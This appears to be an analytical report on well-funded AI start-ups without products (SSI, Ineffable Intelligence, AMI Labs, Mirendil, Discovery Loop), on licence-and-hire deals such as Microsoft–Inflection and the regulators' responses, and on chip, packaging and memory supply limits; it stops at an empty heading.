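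## Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs: research without a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs have together raised about $10 billion but sell nothing that a customer could try, whereas anyone can download and test Reflection's Beam. Their founders, Ilya Sutskever, David Silver and Yann LeCun, doubt that the usual approach of training a large model mostly on human text will produce the kind of AI they want, and each is working on a different method. Two other newcomers, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, have raised similar sums to automate AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to do.

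### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. After its first $1 billion, the company raised about $2 billion more at a $32 billion valuation, which Ojha dates to spring 2025 in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*. SSI has about 50 employees, so the valuation comes to about $640 million per employee. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta in summer 2025, and Sutskever now runs the company.

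On 27 July 2026, Nvidia and SSI announced a partnership and an investment by Nvidia in SSI. NVIDIA (2026) said that the money and access to its Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI gave a deadline of 12 months for this increase. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to an unnamed person briefed on the deal. The deal came together within weeks.

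Sources put SSI's total funding at either about $8 billion or more than $7 billion. The higher figure adds Nvidia's reported $5 billion to the $3 billion that SSI had raised by November 2025. The lower one comes from PitchBook, a financial database, and is cited in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). PitchBook probably counted Nvidia's money, because otherwise SSI would have had to raise another $4 billion in eight months without any public report of it. PitchBook may have rounded down or missed part of an earlier round. The $32 billion valuation is more than a year old, and the price Nvidia paid for its shares is not public.

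According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), SSI had mainly used Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Nvidia therefore gained a customer from Google as well as a stake in SSI.

### What Sutskever thinks is missing

Sutskever gave his fullest account of SSI's thinking in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when more data and compute reliably improved results. Scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of human text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He expected a return to research, this time with big computers.

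Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does well but has practised for only 100 hours. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing their reinforcement learning around the tests they want a new model to do well on.

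The evidence since then doesn't settle whether Sutskever is right. Zhipu nearly doubled the score of its GLM models on the Artificial Analysis index in about 11 months with established methods, so those methods clearly still work. But Sutskever would also expect scores to rise if developers train towards the tests. A fairer test would measure how much practice a model needs to become reliable at a kind of work that nobody prepared it for.

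Sutskever would not say how SSI hopes to solve the problem, telling Patel that he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He was also less committed than before to SSI's plan to build superintelligence without releasing anything first. Asked whether this was still the plan, he said "maybe", because the work might take a long time and people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He imagines the eventual system as something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it.

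### Is the gap in research compute smaller than it looks?

SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever argued that the gap in research spending is smaller than these totals suggest. He said that much of the large laboratories' compute goes to inference. A company with a product also needs engineers and salespeople, and some of its researchers have to work on product features, whereas SSI can spend nearly everything on research.

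The argument amounts to a simple product:

research compute = total compute × share used for research

If a large laboratory has ten times SSI's compute but uses 30 percent of it for research, while SSI uses all of its own, the laboratory has only three times as much compute for research. Devoting all its compute to research narrows SSI's disadvantage, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Patel objected that companies like OpenAI reportedly spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. That is consistent with Denain and Wu's estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute in 2024. Their figure already excludes inference, which was Sutskever's main deduction. If SSI had spent its entire $3 billion on compute evenly over three years, it would have spent $1 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's total. The two companies would have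 had equal compute for research on new methods only if 80 percent of OpenAI's development compute had gone to unrelated work, and final training runs took up only about 10 percent.

Sutskever replied that the large laboratories divide their compute among many lines of work and several types of data, so each project gets less. This is a better argument, because if OpenAI had split the $4.5 billion it did not spend on final runs among ten projects, each would have received $450 million, less than half of SSI's hypothetical $1 billion. But OpenAI can move compute to a project that begins to work, and could then spend more on it than SSI can.

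SSI was probably spending much less than $1 billion a year, judging by its target of ten times as much compute. Suppose it spends Nvidia's $5 billion evenly over two years, or $2.5 billion a year. If that meets the target at the same price for compute, SSI had been spending about $250 million a year. If the new chips do twice as much work per dollar, it had been spending about $500 million. OpenAI's development budget in 2024 was 10 to 20 times as large. These estimates would be too low if SSI plans to pay for some of the new capacity later, or if Nvidia is giving it a discount.

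A researcher with a new idea may not need more than that. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 chips from 2017 for any one experiment, which he thought equal to about two current chips. At the price Google pays SpaceX, $250 million a year rents about 2,500 chips. If Sutskever's conversion is right, those chips could run more than 1,200 experiments as large as the transformer's at once.

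Patel answered that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A laboratory can therefore find an idea with little compute but needs a great deal to show that it keeps working in a large model. SSI seems to have reached this stage by July 2026, when it wrote that its research was now "worth scaling".

The established laboratories have meanwhile grown much larger. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it is renting is ready, so SSI's entire $8 billion would cover less than three months of that rent. If Anthropic used only a tenth of the capacity for research, that share would cost $3.7 billion a year, 1.5 times what SSI could spend on compute from Nvidia's investment. SSI's tenfold increase probably brings it closer to where OpenAI was in 2024 than to where OpenAI and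 Anthropic are now.

### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested.

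Silver says human data is like a fossil fuel, in that it gave AI a shortcut but will run out. He wants to replace it with experience, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. His "superlearners" would learn for themselves what works by practising in simulated environments. The technique is reinforcement learning, in which the score for an attempt is called a reward.

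A long task creates a difficulty for this technique, because a program may take thousands of steps before it gets any score at all. One remedy is a value function, a running estimate of how much reward is still to come. After each step, the program corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.60, makes a bad move and then estimates it at 0.30. If α is 0.1 and there is no reward yet, the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 0.57, so it learns from the mistake before the game ends. Sutskever also expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, so he and Silver may be working on some of the same problems.

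AlphaGo began by studying human games, but its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go only from the rules and from playing against itself. Silver hopes to repeat this with science and mathematics. However, games are unusually well suited to the method. A computer can play millions of them quickly, the simulation is perfect because the rules define the game completely, and the winner is never in dispute. An experiment in chemistry can take weeks, and a simulation of it contains errors that a program may learn to exploit. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* describes trial and error outside such closed systems as still unproven.

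Other developers already use a lot of reinforcement learning. Reflection spent more than twice as many chip-hours on it as on Beam's main training run. But Beam was first trained on trillions of tokens, so it could already write code when reinforcement learning began. A superlearner that starts without human data has to discover much of what people already know before it can add anything, and it may be of little use until then. Silver is betting that such a system will eventually go further because human knowledge does not limit it.

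In an earlier paper on the "era of experience", Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton described agents that keep adapting for months or years instead of learning once before release. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* explains that these agents would use an internal simulation to predict the consequences of their actions.

Ineffable has mainly built a team so far. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that four of the six had worked with Silver at DeepMind, including three on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable has also chosen Google Cloud as its only infrastructure supplier and plans to use one of the world's largest clusters of Vera Rubin chips there. The companies did not disclose the number of chips or the price.

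### AMI Labs and world models

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, which usually predict how a situation will change in response to an action. A person can predict that a glass will fall if pushed off a table, without having to push it. LeCun wants machines to have that kind of knowledge, which he has argued for years they cannot get from text alone.

An obvious way to build such a model is to have it predict the next frame of a video. But most of the detail in a frame, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is both unpredictable and unimportant. In the design that LeCun proposed in 2022, while he was still at Meta, the model predicts a summary of what comes next instead:

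1. An encoder, a neural network, turns the current view into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes that summary and a proposed action, and predicts the summary of the next view.
3. The encoder summarises what actually came next, and training reduces the difference between the two.
4. To plan, the system tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

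A well-known weakness of this design is that the encoder can give every view the same summary, which makes the prediction always perfect even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers have to add something to prevent this collapse.

Silver and LeCun both want machines that can predict the results of their actions. In Silver's approach, the agent improves mainly by acting and collecting rewards, while LeCun wants the model to learn mostly by watching, so that it needs far fewer trials.

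The method has worked on a modest scale. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues there published in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm, such as picking up an object and putting it down. The model is a long way from a general system, and it belongs to Meta. Much less is known about what AMI Labs has built since, or how much compute it has contracted for.

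### Mirendil and Discovery Loop: automating the researchers

Mirendil and Discovery Loop want AI agents to find improvements to current models, so they don't depend on one particular replacement for them. Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. *Mirendil’s $1 Billion Series A*, by Chen, reports that the company raised another $1 billion on 12 November. Its chief technology officer, Harsh Mehta, had helped start Anthropic's effort to automate research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026).

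In October, Mirendil reported that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million in compute, and that the agents had written more than 99 percent of the code. Rojas (2026) notes in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that the $10 million includes experiments, data processing and the cost of running the agents, as well as the final training run. The final training run alone for GLM-5.3-Flash probably cost about $8 million.

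The low cost proves little by itself, since a smaller or weaker model is cheaper to train. The saving in labour is more interesting, because a new laboratory normally needs a team to build its training software. But the researcher and the agents could follow published methods, which is easier than inventing better ones. A stronger test should come in early 2027, when Mirendil hopes to release its main model for engineering and research, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

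Mirendil's platform, Lor, runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside its own. Mirendil therefore benefits whenever those models improve, but it pays its competitors for them. Those companies can also use their newest models internally before Mirendil gets access.

Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop also aims to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, judging the result and learning from it. The company is its own first customer and is starting with machine-learning research. Dean says that each member of his team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae notes that the company gave no data for this. The company reports 5,000 automated cycles, or about one per employee per day since August, but it is not known how much each one improved anything.

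OpenAI and Anthropic have more chips and direct access to their own best models, so newcomers that compete with them on automation need some other advantage, such as better software for managing agents or founders who choose better problems. Mirendil and Discovery Loop could still be beaten by the larger labs even if their methods work, while the risk for SSI, Ineffable and AMI Labs is that their methods may be wrong.

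### What the money can rent

Dividing each company's funds by the price Google pays SpaceX, about $8,360 per chip per month, gives a rough upper limit on its compute. The table assumes each company spends all its money on chips over two years. For SSI, it counts only Nvidia's reported investment, because SSI has already spent part of its earlier funds.

| Company | Money counted | Chips it could rent for two years | What is known of its compute |
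|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $5 billion | 25,000 | Vera Rubin systems, for a tenfold increase in compute |
| Ineffable | $1.1 billion | 5,500 | Vera Rubin cluster at Google Cloud, size undisclosed |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 5,100 | little |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | 6,000 | Google TPU cluster running, Nvidia systems to follow |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 6,000 | amount undisclosed |

At the lower price Anthropic first agreed to pay, each company could rent a little over twice as many chips. All five together could still rent only about a third of the 325,000 chips that Anthropic's first agreement came to cover.

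Ineffable's 5,500 chips seem too few for what the company called one of the largest Vera Rubin clusters in the world, since Reflection's lease probably covers about 18,000 chips of the previous generation. But few Vera Rubin clusters may have existed when Ineffable made the claim. Google, which is also a shareholder, may be charging less than the market price, or Ineffable may expect to raise more money before the full bill is due.

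The limit also affects the kind of research a company can do. Discovery Loop wants to run thousands of experiments in parallel (Radical Ventures, *Discovery Loop*). With 6,000 chips, 2,000 simultaneous experiments would get three chips each. Experiments that small can find promising changes, but Discovery Loop would then have to use the same chips to check that the changes still help in larger models. *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications* (Mowry, 2026) describes Mirendil's mixed system of TPUs and GPUs, whose first cluster uses Google's TPU v5p chips. Google introduced these in 2023, but older chips are adequate for small experiments.

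### Why investors pay before there is anything to test

Investors in these companies rely mostly on the founders' past work. Sonya Huang of Sequoia said that fewer than a handful of people had done truly foundational work in AI and that Silver was one of them. In *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*, Jacobs calls Dean and his partners perhaps the most pedigreed founding team in AI. This reasoning has some merit, since Sutskever, Silver, LeCun and Dean each helped create methods that the whole field later used, including some that looked unpromising at first.

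The price also makes sense if success would be valuable enough. If each company ends up worth either $1 trillion or nothing, an investor in Ineffable at a $5.1 billion valuation would break even with about a 0.5 percent chance of success. An investor in SSI at $32 billion would need a 3.2 percent chance. The real thresholds are several times higher, because later investors will dilute these stakes and the money may be tied up for a decade. Even so, they are low enough that an investor who thinks a company will probably fail can still have reason to buy its shares.

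Investors who wait for proof may also miss the chance to buy at that price. Two Sequoia partners flew to London to meet Silver after he left DeepMind. And a company without a product does not have to take researchers off long-term work to fix one, which is one of Sutskever's reasons for staying out of the market.

The weakness of the case is that outsiders can't tell whether p is 3 percent or 0.03 percent. By July 2026, after two years, SSI had released no notable model or research paper. Outsiders have to judge it by hiring, departures and funding, and each of these can mislead. Gross's move to Meta might mean that he doubted SSI's research, or only that Meta made him a good offer. Funding is an especially poor guide because investors influence one another.

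Nvidia, a technically capable outsider, is a partial exception. It invested in SSI after what it called "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research. But Nvidia also gains a large customer and would like others to believe that a breakthrough is near, so its investment is weaker evidence than an assessment by someone with no stake in SSI.

Google lost Silver, Dean and many of their colleagues, but it stands to benefit if any of several new laboratories succeeds. Google or its parent, Alphabet, owns shares in SSI, Ineffable, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and Google rents computing capacity to at least two of them. Because the four laboratories compete with one another, these investments may not reflect a strong opinion about any of their methods.

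These companies could let others check their progress without revealing their methods. SSI could let independent testers measure how quickly its system learns an unfamiliar task compared with a current language model given the same amount of practice. Ineffable could have a superlearner make a prediction that a laboratory can verify. DeepMind did something similar in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in a public match, so people could see that it worked without needing to know its design.

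## Inflection, Adept and Character.AI: newcomers absorbed by larger companies

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, three American start-ups founded in 2021 and 2022, trained their own large models and raised their biggest funding rounds in 2023. A year later each lost its leaders to a much larger company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the people and paid to license the technology without buying the start-ups, an arrangement called a licence-and-hire deal. The companies kept the terms private, so the fees and investor returns below come from press reports.

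| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pi, a companion chatbot | agents that operate office software | chatbots that play characters |
| Money raised | $1.5 billion | about $415 million | about $190 million |
| Deal | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Fee | $650 million | about $330 million | about $2.7 billion |
| What investors received | 1.1 or 1.5 times their money | roughly their money back | about 2.5 times their money for the 2023 round |
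| Remaining business | AI for companies | agents for companies | the chatbot app |

### What Inflection bought

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised $225 million and then, in 2023, another $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. It trained Inflection-2, released in November 2023, on 5,000 of these chips with about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Thinking Machines Lab used for Inkling more than two years later. At the speeds and prices assumed earlier for Zhipu's model, the run would have cost about $25 million, less than 2 percent of what Inflection had raised.

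Microsoft later told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Inflection's next model, Inflection 2.5, did about as well as many competitors on common benchmarks and cost less to train and run than some leading models. Inflection had much more trouble finding users. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) ranks Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, far behind the ninth. Pi was free, and Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had not found an effective business model, according to Daily Maverick.

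Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters that Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million in cash. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* divides this into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Most of Inflection's 70 employees moved to Microsoft. An unnamed source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal, including their pay, probably cost Microsoft more than $1 billion.

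Investors in the $225 million round were to receive 1.5 times their money, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times, Silicon UK reports. That comes to $1.77 billion, far more than Microsoft's fee. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a news article on the deal, reports that Inflection paid the rest from its own cash. If every investor took the full amount in cash, Inflection still had about $1.1 billion in the bank and had spent only about $400 million in two years. It may have spent more, because Microsoft and Nvidia were also investors and may not have taken a payout.

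### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The CMA's decision lists the agreements between Microsoft and Inflection. In outline, they worked like this:

1. Inflection and its shareholders gave up the right to sue Microsoft for hiring the staff. The rest of the deal depended on this waiver.
2. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. The great majority resigned and signed new contracts with Microsoft, while some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.
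3. Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection could still use the technology itself and license it to others.
4. Inflection used the fee to pay its investors, who also kept their shares.
5. Microsoft increased a credit line it had already given Inflection, and lent back some of the engineers it had hired to help the new staff take over.

The licence fee probably reflected what Inflection's investors would accept more than what its software was worth. Microsoft told the CMA it wanted the licence so its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Microsoft had just hired Inflection's team, and the CMA also observed that models quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them.

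Microsoft said it had not wanted to buy all of Inflection because it already had Copilot and had no use for Inflection's chatbot, users or brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the published decision leaves out.

Speed may have been one reason. The letter of intent is dated 1 March 2024, and Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March. Companies must notify the US government before completing a large acquisition, but job offers and a non-exclusive licence do not normally require this. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes wrote in The Information that Microsoft did not want the deal to look like an acquisition.

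A company that buys another also takes on its legal liabilities, which it can often avoid by hiring the staff and licensing the technology instead. It can still be sued, as Google was by families who also sued Character.AI over harm to their children.

### What the authorities decided

The CMA investigated whether Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger. British merger law covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", meaning all or part of a business's activities, but not "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a company could have found separately on the open market.

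Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets, because each employee had decided individually whether to join, no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and Inflection still owned Pi and its models. The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which it could not have got by hiring 70 people who had not worked together. The team had continued its consumer work inside Microsoft. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

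Inflection's revenue was too low to give the CMA grounds for reviewing the deal, so the CMA relied on a test that applies when the merging businesses together supply at least 25 percent of a product. It put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of British chatbot visits at 60 to 70 percent, but nearly all of that was ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 5 percent or less, so the deal would have failed the test on that measure without ChatGPT.

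The CMA found that it could review the deal, but cleared it on 4 September 2024. Rivals barely knew Pi and thought they could copy its emotional style if customers wanted it. Microsoft's documents contained no evidence that it was watching Inflection closely or responding to its innovations. The CMA's ruling makes it harder to avoid British merger control by hiring a team instead of buying its company, but a larger company can still absorb a weak start-up without much difficulty. That November, Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger in principle, but could not review it because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

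By the reasoning of Britain's CMA, hiring nearly all of a small company's staff can be a merger even when investing billions in a large company is not. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records a March 2025 decision that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The law firm Weil says the CMA also found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, partly because their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive.

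Those investment totals come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. The report is mainly about the large partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentions all three licence-and-hire deals as part of a recent rise in such agreements but does not judge whether any was legal. It warns that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for others to hire engineers.

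The FTC's commissioners did not fully agree about the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) emphasised that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. In May 2025 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a merger review. By mid-2026 Radical Ventures was telling founders that regulators were paying more attention to such deals.

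### Where the people, chips and models went

The people who moved got some of the most senior AI jobs at their new employers. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. The division took charge of Copilot and the Bing search engine, and in August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, a large language model it had trained in-house on about 15,000 H100 chips. Bing's former chief, Mikhail Parakhin, left Microsoft instead of reporting to Suleyman.

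David Luan, Adept's chief executive, went on to run a new Amazon lab in San Francisco. In March 2025 the lab released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser, similar to what Adept had been trying to build. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, became a technical lead of Gemini at Google. He had helped invent the transformer there and left in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot he had developed with Daniel De Freitas, his future co-founder.

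Microsoft also got some of Inflection's chips. The CMA says the overall deal included access to computing clusters, but it does not publish their size. Five months later, Inflection limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its remaining chips. The clusters Microsoft got probably stayed in use, but by a company that already had far more computing capacity than Inflection.

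Inflection made its models available through Microsoft's cloud and turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff but said it would rely more on models from other developers. Google's deal therefore left one fewer company training its own large models, although Character.AI survived.

### Was the money wasted?

Inflection's investors got back more than they had put in. Microsoft bore the cost, and in return it immediately got a working team and what that team had learned from training three generations of models. Venture funds could then invest the returned money in another newcomer.

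The gain to AI development as a whole is less clear. The CMA thought that Inflection was not a strong innovator compared with its competitors, and that they could easily copy many of its features. On that view, Inflection spent much of its $400 million or more repeating other laboratories' work. However, this work also trained engineers. Few had ever built a cluster or model of that size in 2022, but by 2024 Microsoft could hire several dozen who had.

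Character.AI has a better claim to have found something new. In June 2024 it described how it had cut the cost of serving its chatbots by a factor of about 33 since late 2022, mainly by shrinking the model's working memory and using less precise arithmetic. It was answering about 20,000 messages a second, so it had a strong reason to look for such savings and plenty of traffic to test them on. It published the methods, so they were available to every developer, not just Google.

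Google paid $2.7 billion, 14 times what Character.AI had raised, which suggests that it mostly wanted Shazeer and his colleagues. They might have contributed to Google's models sooner if they had stayed. But Google had refused to release their chatbot, and Character.AI let them find out how millions of people would use one.

### Later deals, and companies that nobody absorbed

The same type of deal soon spread beyond companies that train large models. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and hired its chief executive. That December Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Meta instead bought a stake in June 2025, paying about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

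Some large companies do buy startups outright. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, and S&P Global points to Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus, which makes AI agents, as a sign that more companies in that field will combine. A company can also hire a startup's team without paying the startup's investors. Meta avoided a licence fee by recruiting Thinking Machines Lab's founders, but this took about a year and brought in only part of the team.

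S&P Global expects more such deals among start-ups that raised money in 2024, when investors were enthusiastic about AI. Magic, one of these start-ups, raised $320 million in August 2024 to build coding models that could take in 100 million tokens at once, or roughly ten million lines of code. Poolside, another, raised $500 million two months later and planned to improve its models by having them write code, running that code and rewarding them when it worked.

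According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code overtook both. Poolside's idea was sound, since reinforcement learning on code that a computer can test has become standard practice, including at Zhipu and Reflection. But the method was easy to adopt, and OpenAI and Anthropic could apply it to stronger base models with more chips than Poolside could easily match. They also had far more programmers using the results, so Poolside's early start gave it little protection.

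### Three scenarios for today's newcomers

Radical Ventures describes three possible futures for the current newcomers:

- **Bull:** The company reaches the frontier, as Anthropic did after its founders left OpenAI. It needs a distinctive research idea, a product that sells, and steady access to money and compute.
- **Base:** A larger company absorbs the team and technology, through a purchase or a licence-and-hire deal. Investors may receive little.
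- **Bear:** Money and confidence run out first. Staff leave for established companies, and the technology goes unused.

Radical Ventures does not attach probabilities to these outcomes. It invests in many such companies, so it has a reason to present absorption as the normal outcome and failure as the exception. S&P Global judges absorption more harshly, counting start-ups that lost their core staff this way alongside those that went bankrupt. Radical Ventures is more convincing when it warns, against its own interest, that there are few natural buyers and that the number is shrinking, because most of the large cloud companies already have a partner.

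High valuations may be less of an obstacle to such deals than they seem. Inflection was valued at $4 billion, but its later investors accepted a small profit on what they had put in. On the same terms, the investors who had put about $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence by 2025 would receive about $3.3 billion, and Nvidia's reported $5 billion would add another $5.5 billion. The company's unspent cash could cover some of this, and several large technology companies could afford the rest. But Safe Superintelligence's investors would have to give up hope of a far larger return, which they are unlikely to do while other investors still value the company at $32 billion or more.

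New buyers may also appear. Nvidia has reportedly discussed a licence-and-hire deal with Reflection. It already sells chips to most newcomers and owns shares in many of them, so it could take over a team, though it would not bring the customers or cloud partnership that a company like Microsoft would. It would also risk competing with its largest customers.

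## Whether newcomers add computing capacity or compete for it

Whether a newcomer's chips add to the total supply or would otherwise have gone to another buyer depends mainly on how fast suppliers can expand. In 2026, suppliers were expanding quickly but still could not meet demand.

### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them in fabrication plants, or fabs. According to t.media, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. In July, during TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that a new generation of technology takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production.

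TSMC is adding three fabs for its 3-nanometre process. They are due to open in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Until then, TSMC can refit older production lines and get more wafers out of each one. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) puts the company's 2026 capital expenditure at $60 billion to $64 billion. Most of that spending will produce chips in later years. In September, senior TSMC executive Cliff Hou said the company was building nearly 20 fabs at once and still could not fully keep up with demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電：AI產能追不上需求 20座晶圓廠同時蓋廠也不夠應付* (2026).

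The next stage, packaging, joins the processor to its memory. Nvidia's Blackwell package, for example, holds two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. TSMC may raise the price of CoWoS, its version of packaging, by up to 20 percent, and some of its equipment now takes eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. But packaging can expand faster than fabrication. According to the same article, TSMC can package about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims to more than double that to 227,000 in 2027. Wei said in April that demand was growing by roughly 80 percent a year, so the packaging shortage could ease in 2027 if TSMC meets its target. Analysts in 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* are more cautious. They don't expect TSMC to reach 260,000 wafers a month until the end of 2028, though they also expect rival packaging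 companies to add the equivalent of 110,000.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK hynix, which makes HBM for Nvidia, said in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *SKHY Stock Jumps Premarket* reports that demand for HBM was twice what the company could supply. The company now expects the shortage to last through 2030. A year earlier, it had expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025).

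Memory plants also take years to build. SK hynix's $13 billion plant, now under construction, will not start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026) reports that the company has brought forward its schedule for a large site at Yongin but has warned that even this will not meet demand.

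So far, high prices have raised SK hynix's profits much more than its capacity. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capital investment in 2026, only about a third more than in 2025, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK hynix gains if customers fear a shortage and sign early, so its forecasts of a shortage deserve some suspicion. But long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the 14 large customers that signed them are unlikely to have expected a glut.

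Finished chips need a data centre, which normally takes about two years to build. They sometimes also need new generating capacity, which can take up to eight years. In China, power infrastructure is a key constraint on expansion, according to SMM's market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. Ganglani reports that investors also worry about bottlenecks in data-centre construction.

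Supply was tight at all four stages in 2026, but memory looks the tightest, judging by Nvidia's purchase commitments. Between late April and late October, Nvidia raised its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $390 billion. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In July, Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) listed $87 billion of purchase commitments for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, and three months later that figure had risen to $203 billion.

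### What a rented chip cost

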